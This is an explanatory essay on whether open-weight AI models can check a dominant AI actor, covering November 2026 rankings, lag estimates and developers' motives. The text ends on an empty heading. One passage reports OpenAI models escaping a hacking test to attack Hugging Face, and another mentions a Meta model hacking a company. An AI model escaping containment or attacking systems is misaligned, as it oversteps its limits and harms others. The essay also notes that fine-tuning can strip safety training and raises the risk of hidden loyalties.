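# How open AI models as a check on power depend on a few developers who can stop releasing them

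## What open weights are and how they could check a dominant AI actor

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and everyone else uses it through the developer's service. The most capable models are closed, but some people still see open weights as a safeguard against one company or government gaining too much power through AI. They argue that if many parties hold capable models that nobody can take back, a lead in AI gives less power to whoever has it. This safeguard depends on developers continuing to release new models, and the strongest open ones come from a handful of developers, most of them Chinese.

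### Weights and what developers publish

A language model is a long calculation. Software converts the user's text into lists of numbers, and the model multiplies and adds these through many successive layers to produce a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the software has the model guess the next fragment of some existing text, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of fragments. Developers measure the total computing used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by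 more than 100 experts.

All that expense produces a file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on a cheap external drive and can be copied over a decent internet connection. Running it takes specialised chips with a lot of memory.

The first long training run produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from post-training. That tendency is therefore stored in the weights, and anyone who has them can remove it with further training.

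AI models range from fully secret to fully public. A developer can put a model inside an app, let outside programs query it through an interface (an API), or let customers fine-tune it without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues count all three as closed. A model is open-weight when its weights are available for download, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. A few projects go further and also publish their training data and training code.

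Only those last projects come close to what programmers mean by open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the data and the training code. Llama came with a restrictive licence and code for running the model, but no training code. Journalists and companies still call such models "open source", by which they usually mean open weights.

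Someone who downloads an open model can adapt it, sometimes a great deal, but the means of making its successor stay with the developer that trained it and published its weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ends on this point. It recalls that when OpenAI announced a plan to be open in 2016, critics feared that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model could run a frontier laboratory. Instead, the essay says, people can use an open model but can't improve on it. That is a little too strong, since post-training does improve models at particular tasks, but the essay is right about who can build the next generation.

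### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model keeps control of it after launch. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone on release risks, notes that such a developer can still update the safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke a customer's access, or shut the model down. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do none of this to their copies.

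Hosts, the sites and cloud services that store weights for download or run models for customers, keep some control. Hugging Face, the main public repository, can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for casual users. It does little to stop determined users, because anyone who saved a copy can post it elsewhere. Saved copies also make flaws harder to fix. A closed developer can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, while a developer that has released weights can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

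Licences do not guarantee developers control over how their open models are used. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, yet Özcan and colleagues report an allegation that Chinese military users used them anyway. This failure of enforcement is a problem for anyone worried about misuse, but it is also much of what makes open weights useful as a check on power, because if Meta cannot stop a foreign army from using its model, it presumably cannot stop a newspaper or a rival firm either.

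A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, but those people can still lose the ability to run them. Anyone who rents chips can lose access to them, and a government that cannot delete every copy can still punish people for running one. Access is fully irrevocable only for people who own enough hardware and whose government leaves them alone.

### The argument for open models as a check

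*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could make it easier to seize a state. In the past, anyone who did so needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and police, who could refuse and sometimes did. AI systems able to do their work would remove that need. The report describes three dangers. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt across government and the military. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities useful for a coup, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

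Open weights help mostly against exclusive access to AI. They help somewhat against hidden loyalties, because outsiders can examine a model whose weights they hold and can use an independently developed model to inspect a suspect one, though an open model could have a hidden loyalty of its own. They do very little against an army of machines that obeys one person, since running a model on a server does not stop a drone.

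With exclusive access as the target, the argument runs as follows:

1. A company or government, here called the dominant actor, gains a lead in AI and could abuse it.
2. Other parties hold open models close enough to the frontier, meaning the capability of the best models that exist at the time, to compete with the dominant actor, defend themselves against it, investigate it or refuse its terms.
3. Nobody, including the dominant actor, can switch those models off.
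4. The lead therefore gives the dominant actor less power than it would have if everyone else relied on closed models.

How close an open model must be to the frontier depends on its use. A firm that fears a price rise needs a model that can handle its ordinary work, and last year's may be good enough. A ministry whose network is under attack from a frontier model needs, within the week, a model much closer to that level.

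An incident in July 2026 came close to a real case of open weights checking a dominant AI actor. OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face's servers. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face first tried to respond to the attack with a commercial frontier model, but the provider's safety guardrails blocked the work, so it switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. However, the guardrails were a clumsy precaution rather than an abuse of power, and OpenAI disclosed its own part in the attack. The case is therefore good evidence that an open model is useful as a fallback, but weak evidence about how it would help against an opponent who fights back.

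People make stronger and weaker versions of this argument. The most common version is commercial. The signatories of a July 2026 industry letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), argue that open weights keep the gains of AI from ending up "concentrated in a few hands" and protect customers from depending on a single provider. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case for Meta's models in 2024. The essayist at Astral Codex Ten, who is neutral on open weights overall, makes a case based on personal independence. Only an open model can truly belong to its user, the essayist argues, and in an economy built on AI this might decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Fewer people openly advocate the political version, which concerns coups and seizures of power. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, includes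 checks and balances that make power grabs harder among the possible remedies, but immediately warns that distributing powerful AI widely carries risks of its own.

These versions of the claim require different levels of capability from open models. Open models can compete on price even when they are considerably less capable than closed ones, but with that gap they probably cannot help people resist a government or company that is using the best AI in the world against its opponents. Evidence for the commercial claim, that open models bring cheaper services and more choice of supplier, therefore does not support the political one.

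### The case that open weights arm the wrong people

Open weights that reach a dominant actor's opponents also reach everyone else. Bengio and colleagues describe how a malicious user can undo a model's safety training, remove the code meant to block harmful uses, or fine-tune the model for a harmful task, all without a provider monitoring the use. Özcan and colleagues add that users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for something harmless.

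Supporters of open release answer that good users get the same tools as bad users and outnumber them. Zhang doubts that this is enough in computer security. Defenders have to cover every opening, while an attacker needs only one. Operators of important systems also hesitate to put AI tools in charge of defence because the tools are still unreliable. In early polls that Zhang cites, experts leaned towards expecting attackers to have the advantage, at least in the short term. The imbalance may be worse in biology. Dario Amodei, head of the closed developer Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while defences against the virus would take years.

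*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source. It says that it is easy to be disproportionately scared of terrorism, and that a more central risk is North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people, which it cannot do now. This objection bears directly on the argument for open weights as a check, because they take power away from whoever is in the lead and give some of it to governments that are further behind and possibly much worse.

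Bengio and colleagues discuss one reply, which is to judge each release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. This risk may be small for any single release, but they warn that many small additions can add up to a large one. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to their report, this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. How well such measures hold up against real attackers is still uncertain.

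The Astral Codex Ten essay gives a more unusual reply. It argues that past bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and that AI will double their effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold. A small disaster would therefore come well before a large one, and governments would respond by banning open weights. The author finds this reassuring, but it is alarming for anyone who counts on open models as a check, because the check would disappear after the first serious disaster.

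The risks of open models and their value as a check both depend on how close they are to the frontier, since a weak model would not help an attacker much or restrain a dominant actor. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports this gap as a reason for concern, but it would encourage someone who hopes open models can check a dominant actor.

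An open model can remain dangerous long after it has stopped being an effective check on power. A model that can help someone make a pathogen today will still be able to in five years, and only better defences in the outside world reduce that danger. But its value as a check depends on how it compares with the dominant actor's current models, and that comparison gets worse with every closed release.

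### Where the argument needs new models

Released weights can't be recalled, so people keep the models they have downloaded. This supports only the third step of the argument. The second step requires open models to be close to the frontier, so developers have to release better ones to keep up with each new generation of closed models.

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models reached the level that the best open models have now. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year, and the Astral Codex Ten essay at about six months. If open releases stop, downloaded copies will still work as before. But if closed developers carry on and nobody improves the old weights, the lag will grow by a year every year, so a six-month lag will become eighteen months after one year and thirty after two.

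The supply of open weights can also weaken while releases continue. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that companies that publish weights do not always publish those of their most advanced models. If a developer keeps its flagship (its most capable model at the time) closed and releases a smaller one, it is still listed as an open developer, but open models fall further behind closed ones.

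The supply of open models can fail in at least five ways. A developer of open models can decide to keep its next model closed. Its government can order it to. Developers of closed models can cut off distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Governments or cloud companies can deny developers of open models the computing power they rent. And a country can outlaw the use or hosting of open models, even though the files would still exist.

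## Who releases the strongest open models

When a developer stops releasing open models, users lose little if they can switch to another open model that is nearly as good. In November 2026, users had such an alternative to almost every developer that publishes weights. The exception was Moonshot AI of Beijing, whose newest model was well ahead of every other open one.

### How Artificial Analysis scores models

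The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on AI models, and both Anthropic and Google cite its ranking. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter.

The company rebuilt the index in late October 2026. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, 60% of the weight in the new version 5 comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model then does better on the test than on similar work elsewhere. The grading also became stricter. The most heavily weighted coding test has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, and a solution earns credit only if the project's maintainers would merge it.

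These changes widened the gap between the best open model and the best closed one from 3 points on the previous version to 12 points on version 5, although the models themselves had not changed. IT之家 attributes this to scores that developers had tuned on public questions. The new version also gives more weight to long tasks that models carry out by themselves, and closed models may be better at those. Under either explanation, a small gap on a public test is poor evidence that an open model could counter a dominant actor's best system.

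### The ranking in November 2026

The scores below are from version 5.0.1 of the index, as listed around 22 November on *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' open-weight comparison page. The last column shows the number of services on which Artificial Analysis had benchmarked each model.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 |
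| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 35 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 33 | 27 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | 29 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 4 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 4 |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | 30 | 1 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 10 |
| Institute of Foundation Models | UAE | K2 Horizon | 18 | 1 |
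| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 | 18 | 5 |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 9 |

Six of the top seven developers are Chinese. The best closed model at the time was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That was 19 points above the best open model. The gap had been 12 points when version 5 came out a few weeks earlier, and it grew because closed developers released new models.

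The table includes only some models, and it understates Alibaba's position because the company's only entry is a small model with 27 billion weights. Alibaba's larger models do better in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which uses a different scale called the Progress Index. On 20 November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 341 points, Hy4 had 327, and Alibaba's best large model had 320, one point less than Xiaomi's. StepFun and MiniMax, also Chinese developers, had 318 each. In all, eight Chinese developers scored between 318 and 327, and Moonshot was 14 points ahead of the best of them.

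Artificial Analysis counts a model as open-weight only if people can download the weights, so Hy4 and Mistral Large 4 belong in the ranking. In late November, GLM-5.4, the successor to GLM-5.3, did not yet qualify because Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) was offering access to subscribers but had not published the weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to release them "after completing necessary safety hardening".

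Amazon joined the list on 1 December, when it released Ergo with open weights. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat every other open model it tried on a private set of tasks from its own businesses, scoring 65.4% against 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 85.3% on the same tasks. Amazon is not a neutral judge of its own model, and Ergo scores below Kimi on the Progress Index.

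Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is also uneven. IT之家 reports that it led all models, open and closed, with 67% on a test of command-line work. But it scored 37% on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap is also wide in hacking, the ability that matters most to someone under attack from a frontier model. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives benchmark results released with the weights, in which Kimi scored 20.7 on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4, and GLM-5.3 scored 15.

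Moonshot holds a similar position in Agent Arena, which ranks models on how they perform when people use them for real, long tasks. It records whether users confirm that the job is done, complain, or have to correct the model, and how often the model's commands fail. IT之家 reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

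### Who runs the open models

Most people who use a large open model do so through a hosting company, since few own machines that can run one. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision. Even a compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家, so a home computer can't run it. In practice, access to the best open model depends on companies that have bought or rented a lot of chips.

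The service counts in the table roughly indicate where those companies have put their effort. Of the 111 services, 91 (82%) are for Chinese models, including 75 for models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. Many of the hosts are American, including Databricks, Baseten and Modal, so people who use a Chinese open model often don't deal with its developer. If DeepSeek closed its own service, its customers could move to another host the same day.

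Four of the twelve models ran only on their developer's own service: Hy4, Ling, Mistral Large 4 and K2 Horizon. Outsiders can still download them, but if the developer stopped serving one, its users would have to wait for someone else to host it. Hy4 had been in the table for only a few days, which may be the whole reason it had one host.

These shares measure supply, and shares of use could be quite different. Artificial Analysis sometimes lists a host more than once for the same model, and one popular service can carry more traffic than ten obscure ones. The counts also leave out companies and governments that run the weights privately.

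### How far behind the open models are

A score gap of 19 points is hard to interpret, so several people have converted such gaps into time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index. The index uses a statistical method from exam scoring to estimate test difficulty and model ability together, which puts models from different years that were given different tests on one scale. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

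Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no one had released a better open model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date. Earlier flagships had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, and 95 for Kimi K3.

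Another chart, by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, makes the same kind of comparison using the Intelligence Index. In June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind the frontier. The widest gap on the chart was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Only 23 of the 324 open models on the chart were better than every open model before them. The others may have been cheaper, smaller or better at one particular job, but they didn't help keep open models close to the frontier.

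Both estimates are lower than the roughly six months in the Astral Codex Ten essay, and both probably understate the lag that matters for a check on power, because they compare open models with the models closed developers sell. Raschka notes that those developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A dominant actor would use its best model whether or not the public could buy it.

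The estimates are also unstable. The best closed model's score rises in steps, one for each release, so a slightly lower score can match an open model to an earlier closed one. Ergo is 14 points below Kimi on the Progress Index, which adds 84 days to its estimated lag. Scores also change over time, and Kimi's fell from 341 points on 20 November to 337 on 3 December. The evidence reasonably supports an estimate of about three months for the best open model, but nothing more precise.

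A lag in months also does not show how much models improved in that time. On 3 December, Kimi was only 93 days behind, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 31 points higher on the Progress Index, more than twice the gap between Kimi and Ergo.

### What would be left if a developer stopped

A simple way to see how much the open supply depends on a developer is to remove that developer from the ranking and look at the best score that remains. This is what happens with the scores of 22 November:

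| Developers removed | Best remaining open model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Any one developer except Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Moonshot | Hy4 | 35 |
| All Chinese developers | Inkling 2 Small | 31 |
| All Chinese and US developers | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| All Chinese and US developers, and Mistral | K2 Horizon | 18 |

The best score among open models would fall by 11 points without Moonshot and by 15 without any of the Chinese developers.

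Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Until it did, IT之家 reported, Artificial Analysis listed the model as not yet released, and the best score among models with published weights was 32. When Moonshot uploaded the weights, the best open score rose to 46. If Moonshot had decided to withhold them, or been forced to, the best model available to people who rely on open weights would have scored 14 points lower, and they could have done nothing about it.

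The supply used to depend less on one company. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put models from Moonshot and Xiaomi level at 54 points and one from DeepSeek at 52. Any one of the three companies could have dropped out without lowering the best score, and losing both leaders would have lowered it by only 2 points. Those scores come from an older version of the index, and Raschka warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests as much as from the models, so only the gaps within each list are meaningful here. Those gaps still show a real change, because in November no other developer could have replaced Moonshot without lowering the best score.

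Amazon's Ergo makes the loss of Chinese developers look less severe. Artificial Analysis' comparison page of 22 November predates Ergo, but Ergo's 323 points on the Progress Index give a rough estimate of its Intelligence Index score. Chinese models with 322 to 324 points scored 30 to 33 on the Intelligence Index. If the revision that took 4 points off Kimi also lowered the others, Ergo would be about level with Hy4, at 35. So the best non-Chinese model is probably between 32 and 35, and losing every Chinese developer would set open models back barely more than losing Moonshot alone. Raschka's lags support this. Without any Chinese models, the lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, and removing only Moonshot's models would probably have made it about as long.

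Removing Meta would not lower the best score among open models from non-Chinese developers. Artificial Analysis' comparison page leaves out Meta's open model, Muse Spark Open, but Amazon compared it with several others. It scored below Mistral Large 4 on two coding tests, a test of office automation and a test of scientific research.

A single overall score can also obscure how few open models are good at a particular kind of work. On the office automation test, which outsiders ran, Ergo scored 70.0 and Kimi 73.3, so a business that lost access to Chinese models would lose little. On the scientific research test, Amazon measured 35.7 for Kimi and 21.3 for Ergo. No other open model in Amazon's comparison scored above 6, though the comparison did not include DeepSeek's models. Before December, a research group outside China that lost access to Chinese models would have had almost no capable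 open models for this work.

The removal test is a snapshot and doesn't measure how fast other developers would catch up, which is where losing a single company differs most from losing a whole country. On 17 November, the second-best open model in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of the same page, was DeepSeek's, with 33 points. Five days later it was Tencent's, with 35. The lead among open models also moved from Moonshot and Xiaomi in April to Z.ai in June and back to Moonshot in November. If Moonshot stopped, one of its Chinese rivals would probably reach its present level within months. If all the Chinese developers stopped, only a handful of developers elsewhere would be left to catch up, and none of them has led the open models in 2026. Ergo suggests that they could, but it is one release by a company whose main business is something else.

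### When developers stop for the same reason

Counting developers makes the supply look safer than it is, because it treats each one as a separate source. Suppose that five developers release strong open models and that each has a 0.2 chance of stopping within the next few years. These probabilities are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. If the five decide independently, the chance that all of them stop is

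0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032,

or about one in 3,000. Now add a 0.1 chance that their government orders all five to stop. The releases then end if the order comes, or if it doesn't come and all five stop anyway:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.10.

The chance of losing everything is now about 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the order. Having ten developers in the same country instead of five would still leave the chance at 0.10.

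Adding a developer in another country makes it much less likely that every developer stops. Suppose a sixth developer, which the order does not bind, also has a 0.2 chance of stopping. The chance that all six stop is then about 0.02, a fifth of what it was with five. One foreign developer lowers this chance more than any number of extra domestic ones would. But if its models are much weaker, it does little for the quality of the open models that remain.

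With the same made-up numbers, the chance that one particular developer, such as the current leader, stops releasing models is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The 0.1 is the chance that the order comes, and 0.9 × 0.2 is the chance that it doesn't but the developer stops for its own reasons. Losing the leader is therefore almost three times as likely as losing all five developers, and with the November scores that loss alone would remove 11 of the 46 points. It would also be easier to recover from, since four rivals might still be releasing models.

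An order, for which China's export rules are one possible basis, is only the clearest example of a cause that could stop several developers at once. Developers that distill the same closed models can lose access to them together, as can developers that rent chips from the same clouds. Competition can also link their decisions. If the market leader closes its best model and makes more money, its rivals may follow, though one might stay open to win the customers the leader left behind. The calculation also treats stopping as all or nothing, so it leaves out developers that keep only their flagships closed.

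## Why companies release weights and why they stop

No law requires the developers in the November ranking to publish their weights. They give away expensive models, even to competitors, because they expect to gain in some other way. If they stop expecting that, they can keep the next model closed.

### What a developer gains from a release

Cheap open models limit what closed developers can charge. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, estimates that hosts generally offer open models at less than a tenth of the frontier developers' prices. If those developers raised their prices fivefold overnight, Alderson expects a huge number of customers would switch, especially for less demanding work, and the threat of this alone keeps prices down. Similarly, once a generic drug is on sale, the original manufacturer cuts its price and tries to earn more from newer treatments.

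Low prices help a company that releases its weights only if it makes its money elsewhere. Meta makes its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell access to their models, according to Fortune (2025). A company like Meta can hurt its rivals' business without doing much harm to its own.

Competition between hosts doesn't always lower the price, however. In July 2026, seven providers were already offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, which was $3 per million input tokens (short fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens.

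A release can also win over programmers, who then write tools for the model and improve it for free. *Open Weight Durability*, an essay from September 2026, gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running models quickly on ordinary machines. But its author thinks this benefit has shrunk, because most models now work in much the same way and can be swapped within the same software. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) supports this, listing seven programs that can run the company's latest large open model, including llama.cpp and vLLM. These programs also run competitors' models, so programmers can drop Meta's model as easily as they adopt it.

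Open weights make it easier for companies to sell to foreign customers. A German hospital that would never send patient records to a server in Beijing might still run a Beijing company's model on its own servers. Companies also release models for prestige, which probably helps them hire researchers, though the benefit is hard to measure.

Some developers release weights because they lack the chips to serve everyone who wants the model. An expert quoted in Scientific American says Chinese laboratories talk about their limited computing capacity "all the time". When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, American hosting companies run the model on machines that the developer could not have bought or rented itself. The expert doesn't think the chip shortage fully explains why Chinese developers favour open weights, but to the extent that it does, they would have less reason to publish if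 they had more chips.

Companies that sell something people need in order to use a model may have the steadiest motive to release weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever people run open models, and training its own lets it make sure they run well on its hardware. The developer Thinking Machines sells post-training to customers who want an open model adapted to their work, though *Open Weight Durability* says it is unclear whether this can make a profit. Amazon, which released Ergo in December, rents out computers. But these companies also have a reason to let someone else pay for the training. Amazon offers Meta's weights on its cloud, so it can earn money when customers run a model it didn't train.

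### What makes a developer stop

A developer's reasons to release can stay the same while its reasons to withhold grow. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release brings $50 million worth of publicity, hiring and free improvements, and that publishing the weights costs the developer half of what it could have earned by selling access. If the model would have earned $20 million, publishing it costs $10 million and is clearly worth it. If the next model would earn $400 million, publishing it costs $200 million, and the developer does better to keep it closed, even if its managers believe in openness as much as before.

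The cost of training doesn't affect this comparison, because the developer has already spent the money when it decides whether to publish. It matters when the developer has to fund its next model. Meta can use its advertising revenue, but a start-up has to persuade investors, who will want to know how a product that competitors can download will make money. *Open Weight Durability* argues that too much money is currently going into AI and that this partly sustains open releases. If so, a fall in investment would hit developers of open models early, since they have less revenue than their closed rivals.

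A developer may also discover during testing that a model is dangerous, which is a good reason to withhold the weights because it could not recall them after release. But it is hard to tell whether a company withheld a model for safety or for profit. The most capable model tends to be both the riskiest to release and the most profitable to sell, so a company that withholds it for profit can truthfully cite the risk.

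### Whether releases last only while they pay

*Open Weight Durability* makes the most direct case that the supply of open models is temporary. Its author favours open weights, but can "all but guarantee" that the models don't pay for themselves at any company that releases them. The essay attributes the releases to current conditions: too much investment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else, the prestige of open development, and lax regulation. The author thinks the leaders of open laboratories sincerely support openness, but suspects they would stop or cut back releases if withholding weights became valuable enough. The essay predicts, for example, that a Chinese developer whose models beat Claude and GPT would not publish them.

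The claim that companies release weights when it benefits them becomes impossible to refute if prestige and goodwill count as benefits, because every release then benefits the company in some way. It also doesn't help predict when releases will end. A more useful version is that a developer stops publishing its best model once it can earn more by selling access than it gains from a release.

OpenAI and Google fit this version. Both sell access to some of the most capable models in the world and release the weights of weaker ones while keeping their best closed. DeepSeek fits it less well. Alderson finds that its licences have become more permissive, while licences for open models have generally become more restrictive.

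Moonshot is the hardest case for the theory. In late October 2026 it had a model far better than any other open one and only about two months behind the best closed models. Customers who wanted that quality without depending on an American closed developer had few alternatives, so Moonshot could presumably have sold access at a good price. It published the weights anyway. Publishing may still have been profitable, because a company that is short of chips loses fewer sales when others host its model. If so, getting more chips would give Moonshot less reason to publish its best model. No Chinese developer has overtaken the closed frontier, so the prediction about that case remains untested.

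The theory also implies that companies such as Nvidia, which profit when people use open models, will release them most reliably. So far, these companies have not made the best open models. Amazon's Ergo is the best sign that a company with a lasting motive to release weights can also make a strong model, but Amazon has only just started.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta is the best test of the theory, because it has gone from open to closed and part of the way back. It helped popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023. When Zuckerberg defended releasing weights in 2024, Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing them did not threaten a source of revenue.

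Mark Zuckerberg was more guarded about releasing models in July 2025. In an open letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised to share the benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as broadly as possible. But he also expected it to bring new safety problems and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", which left the company free to publish or withhold any model.

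By then Meta was losing its place as the leading developer of open models. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* dates the loss to the period after Llama 4's reception in 2025. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of the downloads on Hugging Face, while the community around Llama stalled. Meta reorganised its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 and was closed. *Life After Llama*, an article on the release, notes that Meta was also giving selected customers private access through an API. This put Meta in a position to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for openness was therefore starting to disappear, since Meta now had a model to sell. But he wrote the same day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars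 Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

In October, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Security is a familiar reason, but it is less clear why performance would be one, unless Wang meant that Meta wants to keep its advantage.

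The return to open weights began on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it had distilled from Muse Spark and that can run on a laptop. Meta also promised to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. The same day, Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he presented Meta's open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting close to the American frontier, and that he asked the US government to support American efforts.

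A Meta launch five days earlier had not mentioned open source, and Futurum Group's analysts read the quick change as a response to some event. That seems doubtful, because Meta probably needed more than five days to distil and test a model, and Zuckerberg had promised open Muse models in April. More likely, Meta had already been planning to release something, and competition from China affected how much it released and when.

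Safety also does not explain Meta's actions in August well. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. That was an odd time to promise Muse Spark's weights if safety had been the main reason to withhold them. But Glimmer was a small model, and Meta spent another two months on the large one.

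Meta published that model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training because outsiders would be able to download it. By that date, Meta had also launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Futurum Group's analysts had described Meta's August promise as a commitment to open its flagship, but by October the model was no longer the flagship.

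*Open Weight Durability* sums up Meta's record as promoting open weights when it was behind and stopping when it seemed to be ahead. The dates don't support the second half, because Meta closed Muse Spark when Llama had fallen behind and the company was trying to catch up. A better explanation is that Meta closed its models when it wanted to sell them, and reopened some when it was losing programmers to Chinese developers and wanted support from Washington. This still agrees with the essay's main claim that openness follows the company's interests.

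Meta's return shows that a company can go back to releasing open weights, and quite quickly if it has kept its researchers and computers. After releasing the closed Muse Spark, Meta took about four months to release the open Muse Glimmer and about six to release a large open model. But Meta can stop again just as quickly, since the promises in Zuckerberg's essay do not bind it to publish any later model.

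### Alibaba's move towards its own service

Alibaba has moved towards closed models but still publishes capable open ones. Alderson writes that it increasingly offers new Qwen models first through its own API, and some variants only there. Customers who want those variants have to buy access from Alibaba. In November 2026, Alibaba's best large open model was still about level with those of several other Chinese developers.

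Alibaba has an obvious commercial reason to withhold a model's weights. It runs a large cloud business, and a model available only there brings in customers. Once the weights are public, other cloud companies can offer the same model. Even a few months as the only seller can be worth a lot, since a better model may soon replace it.

Alibaba may also have had political reasons, since China has drafted export rules that could make companies cautious. But the government had probably not yet told Chinese developers to hold back their best models, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Tencent, which also has a cloud business, published the weights of Hy4 the same month. Alibaba's preference for its own API is also what one would expect from a company that sells cloud services.

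### Releasing later, or only the second-best model

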